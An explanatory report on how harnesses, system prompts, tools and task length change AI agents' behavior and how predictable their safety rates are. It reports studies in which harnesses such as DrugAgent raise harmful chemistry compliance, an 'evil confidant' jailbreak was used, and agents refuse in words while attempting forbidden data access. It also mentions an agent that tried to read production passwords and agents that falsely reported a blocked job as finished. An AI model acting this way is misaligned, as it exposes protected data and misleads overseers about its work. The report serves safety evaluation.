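# How predictable AI behavior is as deployment settings, harnesses and time horizons widen

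## What does it mean to predict an AI system's behavior?

An AI system is predictable to the extent that people can tell in advance what it will do, how well it will do it, and how often it will do something they do not want. The systems discussed here are built on large language models, which are networks trained on huge amounts of text to take text in and produce more of it. For some years, people mostly used these models by typing a question and reading the reply. Companies now also connect them to email accounts, code and payment systems, and leave them to work through long tasks with little supervision. The trained network may be identical in all these uses, but the software around it and the length of the work differ, so a test in one setting may reveal a lot or very little about how the system will behave in another.

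*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which proposes the subject as a research field, defines predictability as the extent to which people can anticipate a system's "validity indicators", meaning measurable outcomes such as performance and safety. This is less demanding than predicting every word. For example, someone who asks a model for an original speech would like to know in advance whether it will contain anything offensive, without knowing the exact sentences.

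### One model, several configurations

Suppose an online shop for kitchen appliances puts a model behind a chat window to answer customers' questions about refunds. The *model* is the trained network with its weights (the numbers set during training) fixed. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026) describes it as "a callable learned function", which takes in context and returns output. On its own it cannot remember yesterday's customer, look up an order or send money.

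Those abilities come from the *harness*, the ordinary software around the model, which many engineers call a scaffold. Even the chat window has a simple harness, which collects the customer's message, adds the earlier part of the conversation, passes everything to the model and displays the reply. A more complex harness also controls which tools the model can use, where its notes go, what happens after an error and when the work stops. An *agent* is a model and a harness that can together take actions over several steps. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) summarizes this as "Agent = Model + Harness". Anthropic's guide to testing agents, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, points out that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the harness and the model working together.

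The harness inserts a *system prompt*, the deployer's standing instructions, before the customer's first message. The shop's system prompt is one paragraph of instructions to be polite, explain the 30-day returns policy and promise nothing. Such instructions take precedence over a user's request when the two conflict, according to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Mid-conversation system messages*.

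The chat window works well, so the shop adds a payments tool. The model uses it by making a *tool call*, a structured request that makes software act. OpenAI's *Function calling* explains that the model names the tool and fills in the details, the customer company's own code, not the model, executes the request, and the result goes back to the model as further input. The shop also expands the system prompt to several pages on spending limits, signs of fraud and exceptions for loyal customers. Then a batch of kettles goes out with a faulty switch, and thousands of buyers want refunds. The shop gives the agent seven days and a fixed budget to settle the claims, chase missing serial numbers and catch people who claim twice.

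The model's weights haven't changed, but a message that used to produce a paragraph of text may now produce a bank transfer. A *run* is one complete attempt at a task, from first input to last action. A *configuration* is one combination of model version, harness, system prompt, tools and limits on the run. The shop changed its configuration on purpose, but configurations also change without the user doing anything. For example, Anthropic periodically updates the system prompt behind its own chat apps, according to its *System prompts* page.

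The *horizon* of a run is its length, which can be measured in several units. The kettle job lasts a week, which might amount to 4,000 steps, several million tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), or 60 hours of a competent clerk's time. The independent evaluator METR measures tasks by how long they take a human. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a "50%-time horizon" of two hours means that the agent should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a human expert two hours. It does not mean that the agent can work alone for two hours, a misreading common enough that METR (2026) put it first in a list of clarifications. METR also does not count many small jobs as one long task, so a thousand separate one-hour problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times. By the same rule, a week of unrelated refund questions is not a long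 task. The kettle job counts as one because each payment shrinks the budget for the next, and a mistake on Monday about who has already claimed can remain in the agent's notes until Sunday.

### Three meanings of "predictable"

If someone asks the shop's manager whether the agent is predictable, she could reasonably answer any of three different questions.

She might check for *agreement between runs* by giving the agent the same claim ten times and seeing whether it does the same thing. Often it will not, because a language model computes a probability for each possible next token and the software then picks one by chance. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that commercial services can return different outputs even when the software is set to always take the most probable token. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent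 Reliability*, measure an agent's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the proportion of runs in which it succeeds. A claim that the agent settles correctly nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one it settles correctly half the time scores 0. A claim it always gets wrong scores 1, so a high score does not mean the agent is accurate. The share of a model's error that comes from inconsistency between runs, rather than from a steady mistake, is its *error-incoherence*. Inconsistency still matters to users. Anthropic calculates that an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs gets three in a row right only 0.75³, or about 42%, of the time.

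Or she might care about *carry-over*, whether a score from one setting holds in another. Suppose the chat version applied the returns policy correctly in 97% of test conversations. She would want to know whether that figure holds once the agent has the payments tool, or on day five of the kettle job. An agent can pass the agreement test in every setting and still fail this one completely. For instance, it might always refuse claims that lack a receipt when it works in the chat window, but always pay them when it has the tool.

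The remaining kind of prediction is *rate forecasting*, which means estimating before release how often a given behavior will occur in use. For example, a forecast might be that a system will pay three in every ten thousand claims without checking the customer's identity. This would not predict whether the system will check identity on any particular claim.

Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly than any of these, to mean whether an agent's stated confidence matches its results. For example, claims it is 80% sure about should turn out right 80% of the time. That would help the shop decide which claims to pass to a clerk. But an outside observer with good records may be able to predict an agent's behavior even if its stated confidence is worthless.

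### Variation is not unpredictability

Consider requests that the shop wants refused, such as a refund on a kettle bought two years ago and used every day since. The same model refuses 90% of them in harness A and 40% in harness B. That is a large difference for a change of software, but the shop can plan around it if it knows both rates and they hold steady. Out of 10,000 such requests, it should expect about 9,000 refusals in harness A and about 4,000 in harness B. If the runs are independent, the first count will nearly always be within 100 of that estimate and the second within 150.

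Now suppose that the shop has only a single figure, an average refusal rate of 65% from a test that sent half its requests through each harness. A forecast based on that average would be 2,500 refusals too low for harness A and 2,500 too high for harness B. The average would also have been different if the testers had split the requests differently.

The Brier score, a standard way to grade probability forecasts, can measure how much accuracy a forecaster loses by using the average refusal rate across harnesses. It squares the gap between the forecast and what happened (1 for a refusal, 0 for none), so lower is better. Over an equal mix of the two harnesses, a forecaster who knows which one is running and states 90% or 40% accordingly scores 0.165 on average, while one who always states 65% scores about 0.228. The difference of roughly 0.06 comes from not knowing which harness is running.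 The other 0.165 comes from chance within each harness, so it remains even when the forecaster knows the configuration. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this remaining error with a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time, for which even the best possible forecast scores 0.21 on average.

That paper therefore defines unpredictability relative to the forecaster, as the loss that the best predictor within a given budget still incurs. It imagines six self-driving systems that all succeed on 62.5% of journeys. The first system's failures depend in a simple way on how winding the road is, the second's on how thick the fog is, and the third's and fourth's on both. No simple formula helps much in predicting the failures of the last two. A passenger who knows the route and the weather can make a sensible decision about the first four systems, but the 62.5% figure alone is not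 enough to make one about any of the six.

The distinction between predictable and unvarying behavior is much older than AI. Walter Shewhart developed statistical quality control at Bell Telephone Laboratories. Under his 1931 definition, reproduced in Pyzdek's *Statistical Process Control*, a phenomenon is controlled when past experience lets us predict, "at least within limits", how it will vary. In *Statistical Method from the Viewpoint of Quality Control* (1939), his model case was drawing numbered chips from a bowl, with each chip put back before the next draw. No one can predict the next chip or make the samples vary less, but the differences between samples are "predictable in a probability sense". An agent in a fixed configuration, facing a steady stream of similar requests, is something like that bowl, and changing its harness is like switching to a different bowl.

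The refund example only resembles drawing from a bowl. In Shewhart's experience, almost all data that people collected under "presumably the same essential conditions" failed to behave like such draws. W. Edwards Deming, who edited Shewhart's lectures, wrote in the foreword that calculations made before a process reaches a state of control are "an illusion if not a delusion". The 90% figure therefore holds only while the process stays steady. If somebody edits the system prompt, or a forum post teaches customers a new excuse, the rate can fall to 70% without warning. The shop should fear a rate that moves for reasons nobody has identified, or a configuration whose rate nobody has measured.

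### Why release decisions turn on rates

When a company decides whether to release an agent, it is deciding about every run that will follow, possibly millions of them. It needs to know roughly how often each kind of bad outcome will happen and how bad each one is. Agreement between runs cannot establish this, since an agent that pays every fraudulent claim is also consistent. Carry-over from test conditions to conditions of use matters a great deal, mainly because it limits how accurate a forecast made from tests can be.

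The rate of a behavior can be predictable even when a single run isn't, because chance averages out over many runs. Suppose the agent wrongly pays 2% of claims. Whether it wrongly pays the next one is mostly chance, and it could easily make no wrong payments or five in the next hundred claims. In a million claims, if the mistakes are independent, it will make about 20,000 wrong payments, almost certainly within 500 either way. The relative error of the forecast shrinks with the square root of the number of claims. Independence is a doubtful assumption, though, if a single bad note in the agent's memory can affect a whole day's payments.

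*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) explains how to estimate the risk of rare failures. A single output either shows the bad behavior or does not, but the probability behind it is a continuous quantity, which testers can estimate by sampling the same request many times. If request *i* has probability *pᵢ* of producing the behavior, the chance of at least one bad output across *n* requests is 1 − (1 − *p₁*)(1 − *p₂*)…(1 − *pₙ*). If each of the shop's runs has a 1-in-100,000 chance of sending money to the wrong account, a test of 1,000 runs has only about a 1% chance of catching it even once, so the test will probably find nothing. Over a million runs after release, the shop should expect ten such payments, and the chance of seeing none is below 1 in 20,000.

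Most existing tests were not designed to produce such forecasts. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, argue that these tests offer limited evidence about how often undesired behavior will occur in use, because they cover too little, do not resemble real use and are generally recognizable as tests. Unlike vaguer safety claims, a forecast rate can also be checked, because the developer can measure the same rate after release, as OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) points out.

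Even when the rate of a failure is known, someone has to judge how severe it is. A thousand refunds that arrive a day late do less harm than one that empties the shop's account. Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of their overall reliability score because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1% would still have a respectable average. The shop needs a separate forecast for each behavior it cares about, and for the worst of them, the tolerable rate may be too low to measure with any test it can afford.

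### Two routes to assurance

*Assurance* is confidence that a system will behave acceptably in use, justified by evidence that others can check. The shop could look for it in two places.

The shop could restrict the conditions of use by fixing the model version and the system prompt, capping each payment at $50, having the payments code reject any order number missing from the database, and ending each run after 200 steps with a handover to a clerk. It would then only have to test what can happen within those limits. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* calls the conditions under which people can predict valid operation a "validity envelope", and argues that even a fragile system is useful if its users know where the envelope ends. Engineers in other industries speak of an operating envelope, outside which nobody may use the machine. Finding out which conditions matter and then enforcing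 them is hard. The shop can fix its prompt but can't control what its customers do, and each limit rules out some of the work it wanted an agent to do.

Or it could try to show that good behavior holds across conditions: that the agent turns down fraudulent claims in any harness, under any reasonable prompt, on day seven as well as day one. This would be more useful, because the shop could replace its harness next month without starting again. But there will always be more untested configurations than tested ones, so even a long list of passed tests is not enough without some reason to believe that the next setting will resemble the tested ones.

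The choice between them depends partly on how much behavior changes when the surrounding software changes, which researchers can measure. If behavior hardly changes, tightly restricting that software adds little safety. If it changes by 50 points, a test result from one harness is nearly useless for predicting behavior in another, and the shop should control which harness it runs.

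## How much does the software around a model change its behavior?

Changing the harness around a fixed model sometimes has almost no effect and sometimes changes the model's rate of misbehavior by 70 percentage points. Average effects tend to be small. Large effects occur in particular pairings of model and harness, and testing the same model in another harness would have done little to predict them.

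*MedicalHarness* (2026) divides the variation in test scores into parts that come from the model, the harness, the interaction between the two, and chance differences between repeated runs. Interaction means that the effect of a harness depends on the model. If a harness adds 5 points to every model's score, there is no interaction, and the average effect can be used to predict how the harness will change the next model's score. If it raises one model's score by 15 points and lowers another's by 15, the average effect is zero and doesn't help predict either change.

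### Four configurations and 60,112 answers

In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) gave six leading models the same safety questions in four configurations and scored 60,112 answers. The models were the February 2026 versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Llama 4 Maverick, Mistral Large 2 and DeepSeek V3.2. The questions came from four benchmarks. BBQ tests whether a model relies on social stereotypes, and TruthfulQA tests whether it repeats popular misconceptions. A combined set from XSTest and OR-Bench tests whether it refuses dangerous requests without refusing harmless ones that sound dangerous. The fourth benchmark tests for *sycophancy*, or agreeing with whatever the user seems to believe.

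In the baseline configuration, the model received each question in a single call and answered it. The other three configurations put a harness in between:

- The *ReAct* harness runs a loop. The model writes down a thought, may call a tool, reads the result and thinks again, up to five times. The only tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search over the question itself.
- The *multi-agent* harness adds a critic. The model answers, a second call to the same model checks that answer for unsafe, biased, sycophantic or false content, and the model may then revise it once.
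- The *map-reduce* harness divides the work. One call splits the question into sub-questions, and separate "worker" calls answer them, each seeing only its own. A final "reducer" call gets the original question and the workers' answers, and settles on a reply.

Models gave safe answers 75.9% of the time in the baseline, 75.1% with ReAct, 75.0% with the critic and 68.6% with map-reduce. Before collecting the data, Gringras set 2 percentage points as the smallest difference that might plausibly affect a release decision. ReAct and the critic each changed the results by less than that on average. Map-reduce lowered measured safety by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1), or about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

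The ReAct result is weaker evidence than it looks. That harness calls the model again only if the model has used a tool, and the model did so in only 3,517 of the 14,441 ReAct runs with usable logs. The other three-quarters were single calls with some extra instructions. Unsurprisingly, they resembled the baseline, and they provide little evidence about how an agent that can search the web or send money would behave.

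Gringras also reports that harness type explains 0.5% of the variance in outcomes, while the choice of benchmark explains 15.1%. A harness can matter and still explain little of the variance, because most of the variance comes from differences between questions. A rough calculation shows the scale of the effect. If a safe answer scores 1 and an unsafe one scores 0, the variance of a single answer is 0.737 × 0.263, or roughly 0.194, since about 73.7% of all answers are safe. The four averages above have a variance of about 0.0009 around their own mean, which is less than half a percent of 0.194, so a 7-point drop in one harness out of four adds very little to the total.

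Much of the 15.1% benchmark effect arises because some tests are harder to pass than others, not because models' behavior changed. In the baseline, models passed 90.8% of BBQ questions but only 33.8% of the sycophancy questions. For someone choosing a harness, the relevant figure is the 7.3 points rather than the 0.5%.

### Why splitting a question lowers the score

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, and map-reduce tends to lose the choices on the way.

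A BBQ-style question might describe an older and a younger customer at a bank without revealing which of them needed help with the cash machine, so the right option is "cannot be determined". The splitting step might turn this into two sub-questions, such as what the passage contains about each customer and which customer needed help. The worker that gets the second sub-question isn't given the "cannot be determined" option, and it gets the passage only if the splitting step copied it across, so it may well pick a customer. The reducer has the full list of options, but it would then also have the worker's confident wrong answer. On ambiguous questions of this kind, DeepSeek V3.2 chose the stereotyped answer 2.7% of the time in the baseline and 28.9% under map-reduce.

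Gringras logged the input to each call. Markers of answer options appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step (the other questions may have had no options), but in 0 of 150 inputs to the first worker, 3 of 148 to the second and 5 of 125 to the third.

He then put the options back into every worker's prompt and reran 200 BBQ and TruthfulQA questions on five models. The table shows how many answers were safe.

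| Model | Baseline | Map-reduce | Map-reduce, options restored | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 189 | 157 | 186 | 91% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 162 | 101 | 141 | 66% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 169 | 134 | 156 | 63% |
| GPT-5.2 | 176 | 146 | 158 | 40% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 158 | 143 | 143 | 0% |

Across the five models, map-reduce lost 173 safe answers, and the restored version recovered 103 of them, or about 60%. The percentages for individual models are rough (the interval for GPT-5.2 runs from 4% to 67%). The restored version also told the workers to take the options into account, so that instruction may explain some of the recovery.

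Two other experiments support the idea that missing content causes most of the drop in scores, rather than extra calls or reasoning. When Gringras asked models to reason at length without splitting the question, scores changed by −0.4 to +5.5 points, while map-reduce lowered the same models' scores by 5.5 to 30 points on the same questions. When he gave each of three workers the whole question and combined their answers, the models got 772 of 1,100 multiple-choice answers right, the same number as with a single call.

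This failure is fairly encouraging because an engineer who read the workers' inputs could have seen that something was missing before looking at any scores. Gringras recommends that auditors make this check.

### Question format and scoring

Because the answer options had been lost, Gringras tested how much the format of a question matters by itself. He gave five models 220 questions, each as multiple choice and as an open question. Scores on the four tests differed by roughly 5 to 20 points between the two formats. Without the options, the share of non-sycophantic answers rose from 33.7% to 53.3%, TruthfulQA scores from 79.3% to 85.0%, and BBQ scores from 94.3% to 99.2%. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 85.4% to 76.2%.

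Some of this may be real behavior. A multiple-choice question shows the model the flattering answer, whereas an open-ended question leaves it to come up with an opinion. Similarly, in general knowledge questions, recognizing the right answer in a list is easier than recalling it.

But the two formats also had different graders. A simple program read the chosen letter in the multiple-choice version, and another language model judged the open answers. A lenient judge would raise the safety scores even if the models behaved the same. The drop on MMLU is evidence that the judge wasn't lenient about everything, but it had separate grading instructions for each benchmark, so it could still have been lenient on some of them. Gringras therefore treats the gap as a property of the whole measuring procedure, not of the models.

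The model that looks best can even change with the procedure. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 ranked first in the multiple-choice version, with 57.1% against 42.1% for Opus 4.6, but Opus 4.6 ranked first in the open version, with 75.0% against 60.0%.

Small scoring decisions had large effects throughout this project. In a side test of commercial agent software, the answer-reading code mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer letter, which produced a 48-point gap between two products. Fixing the bug cut the gap to 15 points. *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, Gringras's post about an early version of the study, reported a 16.2-point gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores on BBQ, compared with 4.8 points in the October 2026 text. The open-ended score is 99.2% in both, so only the multiple-choice score changed.

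The format gap also cannot fully explain the map-reduce result. Models did better on open versions of BBQ and TruthfulQA, but they did worse on both under map-reduce, even though it gives its workers something like open questions. This is probably because models in the format experiment always received the full passage and could answer in their own words, whereas the map-reduce workers received fragments and the reducer still had to pick a letter.

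### Small averages can hide large effects

On the sycophancy questions, the map-reduce harness made one model much more sycophantic and another much less, though the average barely changed. The five models with usable data gave non-sycophantic answers 33.8% of the time in the baseline and 34.2% under map-reduce. Opus 4.6 fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4 rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. The other three models each changed by less than 5 points.

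A possible explanation is that the splitting step sometimes removes the user's views. Many of these questions describe someone with particular political views and then ask for an opinion. If the sub-questions leave those views out, the worker has no stated view to agree with. Llama 4's sub-questions repeated the user's leanings, values or opinions in 26% of cases, and those of Opus 4.6 in 50%. When they did, Llama 4 resisted the user's view 12% of the time, compared with 36% otherwise. For Opus 4.6 the figures were 19% and 46%. This is only a plausible hypothesis, because Gringras looked for the pattern after seeing the results, and questions that lead a model to repeat someone's politics may also be harder in other ways.

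The critic's small average change of −0.8 points also masks larger ones, including a fall of 7.6 points on BBQ and a rise of 4.1 on TruthfulQA. A critic that looks for bias seems to make models reluctant to commit to an answer. On BBQ questions where the passage contains the answer, accuracy dropped from 84.9% to 67.9%. The benchmark counts this as a safety failure, although many people would call it excessive caution. Only four of the twelve combinations of harness and benchmark were within the 2-point margin.

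If models react so differently, can a single overall safety score mean anything? Gringras estimated this with a generalizability coefficient, *G*, a measure from educational testing of whether a ranking would survive a change of test. In simplified form,

*G* = *V*ₘ / (*V*ₘ + *V*ₛ),

where *V*ₘ is the variance from lasting differences between models, and *V*ₛ is the variance in their average scores that arises because their relative positions shift between benchmarks and harnesses. A value of 1 would mean that the overall score ranks models the same way whatever benchmarks and harnesses the tester picks, and 0 that the ranking is an accident of those picks. Gringras gets *G* = 0.251. His estimate of *V*ₘ implies that lasting differences between models have a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, and the shifting part about 4.5.

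The 95% interval for *G*, however, runs from 0.000 to 0.879, almost the entire scale. It is so wide because the calculation treats the models as a sample from all possible models, and only five had complete data. The estimate also depends heavily on which benchmarks are included, and rises to 0.58 without the sycophancy questions. The early version of the study estimated *G* at 0.000, and the post concluded that no composite safety score had any reliability. The revised data do not support that conclusion. On this evidence, an overall score could be nearly worthless or rather good, and that uncertainty is reason enough not to base a release decision on one.

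### Chemistry agents and harmful requests

Gringras built simple harnesses and averaged over broad benchmarks. Lee, Sriram and Erichson (2026), in *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?*, took five existing harnesses for scientific work and tested whether models still refuse harmful chemistry requests inside them. They ran four versions of GPT with and without each harness. The table shows the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, when the researchers made the requests openly, without trying to trick the models.

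| Harness | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6-Luna | GPT-6-Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DrugAgent | +70 | +46 | +18 | 0 |
| Biomni | +22 | +10 | −2 | 0 |
| ChemToolAgent | +18 | +4 | 0 | 0 |
| CACTUS | +2 | +4 | +4 | −2 |
| STELLA | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 |

DrugAgent removed most of GPT-5.2's resistance, while STELLA changed almost nothing in any model. A safety test of GPT-5.2 alone would have found 2% harmful compliance and missed the 72% that the same weights reached inside DrugAgent. Because the harnesses bundle system prompts, tools and repeated calls, the study cannot show which part was responsible.

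The sample was only 50 requests, so each one accounts for 2 percentage points. Most of the small entries in the table amount to one or two requests and could easily be chance. The 70-point rise is unlikely to be chance, because it is a jump from 1 request to 36, but its size depends on the counting rule. Lee and colleagues gave each system three attempts at a request and counted the request if any attempt produced a harmful answer. Averaged over single attempts instead, the rate for GPT-5.2 in DrugAgent rises by about 49 points, from 1.3% to 50.0%.

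The table offers only tentative evidence, reading from left to right, that newer models are less sensitive to their harness. *Finding the Right Fit* (2026) adds some support, reporting that *Harness-Bench* (2026) found weaker models to be more sensitive. But all four models in the table come from one company, and the two newest carry a "Luna" label and may differ from the others in more than age. The zero for GPT-6-Luna in DrugAgent means that 2 of 50 requests succeeded with the harness and 2 of 50 without it, and a count of 2 in 50 is compatible with a true rate as high as 14%.

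GPT-6-Luna explicitly refused 46.0% of the direct requests without the DrugAgent harness and only 8.7% with it. Harmful answers stayed rare, but the published totals don't show what the model produced instead. DrugAgent also lowered science exam scores for all three models that have a baseline, so some of GPT-6-Luna's answers may have been bad chemistry. If so, the rate of harm was low partly because of incompetence, which Lee and colleagues think is unlikely to last as models improve. Under adversarial pressure, all five harnesses raised GPT-6-Luna's rate of harmful answers, by 6 to 28 points in the hardest condition.

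A model that scores well without a harness can still score much worse with one. Gemini 3 Pro and Opus 4.6 had the two highest baseline scores in Gringras's study, but under map-reduce Gemini 3 Pro gained 0.8 points overall while Opus 4.6 lost 15.5.

### Capability and cost

The most careful comparisons have been of coding harnesses, and they usually find that the harness changes token use much more than the success rate. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 command-line tasks. With the model held fixed, pass rates differed by 0 to 8 points. Even the 8-point gap had an interval of 0 to 18, because each task is worth 2 points. The number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of about 40. The chat history grows with every step, and the harness resends it to the model each time, so a harness that keeps more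 text in the history can use far more tokens in about the same number of steps.

Vats and Golev also found that each harness failed in its own way with both models. Goose usually stopped when it got stuck, OpenHands-SDK more often ended with a wrong solution or ran out of turns, and OpenCode tended to run out of time. These differences may be more useful than the pass rate for planning human oversight, because it is much easier for a person to deal with an agent that gives up than with one that hands over a plausible mistake.

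Their study ran each combination once, so it cannot separate the effect of a harness from ordinary variation between runs. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) measured that variation by rerunning identical configurations. They tested seven models in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On 45 hard programming tasks, changing the harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning an identical configuration. Changing the model changed 26%. On a larger set of 445 tasks, they could bound most differences between two harnesses to within 5 points.

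There were exceptions, and their direction varied by model. OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks. OpenCode probably trailed with Qwen because Qwen sometimes wrote replies longer than the permitted maximum. Claude Code prompted it to continue, but OpenCode did not, and 33 of the 34 attempts that ended this way failed. A model that writes shorter replies would not have this problem. The same study gives modest support to the idea that stronger models depend less on their harness, since Claude Opus 5.5 passed between 93% and 95% of the easier tasks in all three, though scores that high leave little room for a difference.

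Liu and Han measured cost in money and found smaller gaps between harnesses than you would expect from the token counts. The most expensive harness cost under 10% more than the cheapest with Opus 5.5 on the hard tasks, and three to four times as much with GLM-5.3-Flash. Part of the difference from the factor of 40 comes from the choice of harnesses. Pricing may also contribute, because companies charge much less for text that a model has recently processed, which includes most of the repeated history.

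Other comparisons show larger effects on success. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) notes that GPT-5 scored 33.9% on a public leaderboard of command-line tasks with one harness and 49.6% with another. Different teams submitted these entries, so this is not a controlled comparison. Liu and Han also point to a study in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one, so a harness can score badly because it is poorly connected.

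### Compared with what?

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Just a Wrapper? How Much Do Scaffolds Matter?* They analyzed the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which records the accuracy and cost of 18 models on a range of agent tasks. In the strongest cases, changing the harness gave the same accuracy for a hundredth of the price. After accounting for price and benchmark, they found that the choice of harness explained more of the remaining variation in scores than the choice of model.

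Changing the harness also changed how models ranked against each other. On GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks for general assistants, any two models had only a 58% chance of keeping their relative order, compared with 50% if the order were random.

The authors stress that many of these results depend on the baseline. They mostly compare harnesses that developers built for one benchmark with a single general-purpose one, the HAL generalist, in which the model does everything by writing Python code. Suppose a model solves 5% of some research tasks with no tools, 45% in a generalist harness and 55% in a specialist one. The specialist harness then adds 10 points over the generalist harness, or 50 over no tools. A worse generalist harness would make every specialist one look better by comparison. The share of variation that harnesses explain also depends on which harnesses are sampled, and it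 grows if the sample includes very good and very bad ones.

Differences in baselines and measures explain much of why the studies seem to disagree. Gringras compared his harnesses with a plain call to the model, on questions that need no tools. The plain call already performed well, so adding a harness was more likely to hurt performance than improve it. On the HAL tasks, a model can achieve little without a harness, and the comparison is between good and mediocre ones. Gundlach and colleagues also adjust for price, so a harness that reaches the same accuracy at a fraction of the cost counts as a large effect in their analysis, but would count as no effect in Liu and Han's comparison of pass rates.

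For the kettle shop in the earlier example, the right baseline is the configuration it tested. If it tested the chat window and now wants to release the payments agent, the change resembles putting GPT-5.2 inside DrugAgent, and the old refusal rate may be useless for predicting the new one. If it is only replacing one mature agent product with another, Liu and Han's results suggest that success rates will probably change by a few points, although the bill could change by much more. Testing every pairing would be expensive, but the shop can at least run its old configuration twice to learn how large a difference to expect from chance alone.

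## How do tools and system prompts change what a model will do?

Models often use tools to carry out requests that they would refuse in conversation, and one paragraph in the system prompt can change how often they do this by more than 50 percentage points. Both effects vary so much between models that one model's results are a poor predictor of another's.

The chemistry harnesses changed everything around the model at once. Other researchers have changed only the tools, the system prompt or the wording of the request.

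### A refusal in words and a forbidden call

In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested whether agents that refuse a request in writing also refrain from carrying it out with their tools. They gave six models simulated tools in six regulated fields: pharmaceuticals, finance, education, employment, law and computer infrastructure. In most of the 17,420 runs, a user tried to get data they had no right to, such as patient records from a drug trial. Some users asked directly, while others used a *jailbreak*, a trick for getting around a model's safety training, such as asking it to play an "evil confidant" who ignores the rules. The remaining 3,887 runs used legitimate requests to check the scoring.

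A run counts as a GAP case if the agent's final message refuses the request and reveals none of the personal data planted in the tools, but the agent attempted at least one forbidden tool call. An agent that never refuses has a GAP rate of zero however many forbidden calls it attempts, so the main measure of safety is the share of runs without any forbidden call.

Cartagena and Teixeira ran every scenario with three system prompts that described the agent's role and tools in the same words. The neutral prompt added nothing else. The safety-reinforced prompt added instructions to "verify that the requested action is authorized and appropriate for your role" and to give an explanation if unable to comply. The tool-encouraging prompt added instructions to call tools proactively and use all of them. The table shows the percentage of runs with illegitimate requests in which the model made no forbidden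 call.

| Model | Safety-reinforced | Neutral | Tool-encouraging | Range in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 95 | 80 | 74 | 21 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 38 | 21 | 50 | 29 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 57 | 33 | 24 | 33 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 64 | 30 | 25 | 39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 60 | 23 | 15 | 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73 | 31 | 16 | 57 |

GPT-5.2, Grok and Kimi look interchangeable with the neutral prompt but are up to 16 points apart with the safety paragraph. When the prompt encouraged tool use, DeepSeek made fewer calls while the other models made more. Its average fell from 3.4 calls per run to 1.8, and the share of runs with no calls rose from 7% to 35%. Cartagena and Teixeira could not explain why. An engineer who added that paragraph to the shop's prompt could not have predicted its effect on DeepSeek from its effect on the other five models.

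Even with the safety paragraph, 219 mismatches remained, about 5% of the runs that used it, and every model had some. Mismatches could be far more common without it. Under the tool-encouraging prompt, 211 of GPT-5.2's 266 refusals (79%) came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's.

Some of these mismatches may be less serious than they sound. The scoring uses the agent's last message, written after its tool calls have finished, so a mismatch might be an agent that opened a file, saw patient records and then declined to pass them on. Cartagena and Teixeira reply that the query itself is the violation, because in a real system the data would already have left its source. The tool descriptions also warned the agents that the tools gave access to sensitive data.

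In one run, Claude's reasoning correctly identified the "evil confidant" request as a jailbreak and resolved to follow good security practice. It then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and tried to read four production passwords and keys. The controls blocked the calls, which would have gone through in a system without them. A new employee might reason the same way, but the habit is dangerous if a shop relies on the agent to check claims while the agent relies on the shop's payments code to do the same.

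Claude's lead in the table comes almost entirely from runs in which it called no tool. With the neutral prompt, these made up 74% of its runs. Only 23% of the rest were safe, and on this measure all six models fall between 11% and 24%. Cartagena and Teixeira conclude that Claude mostly avoids tools and is no better at judging requests. This seems too harsh, because any call to a data tool counts as forbidden in four of the six fields, so even an agent with perfect judgment would have made hardly any calls. A fairer test of whether Claude just avoids tools is how often each model uses them when the request is legitimate.

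The researchers also blocked forbidden calls in a third of the runs. Blocking reduced leaks of personal data into the agent's replies, by 6 points for Claude and up to 31 for GLM under the neutral prompt. It did not detectably reduce the share of runs with a forbidden attempt, which changed by at most 4.5 points in any model. But the design almost guarantees this result, because an agent learns that blocking is on only when the software denies a call, and by then the run already counts as unsafe. Agents' behavior after the first denial would be more informative. Early observations suggest that some stop, some try other tools, and a few report that they have finished the job.

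### The same request with and without tools

Every run in the GAP benchmark had tools, so the benchmark can't show what the same model would have done without them. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha et al., 2026) made that comparison with 2,304 prompts and five open-weight models. Each request came in a chat version, a version with tools, and a version with tools and added pressure. A program checked the details of each tool call, such as whether the agent had asked for a patient's protected data or left an approval number blank. This is better evidence than counting every call as a violation, and the program wrongly flagged only 1.4% to 3.4% of harmless runs.

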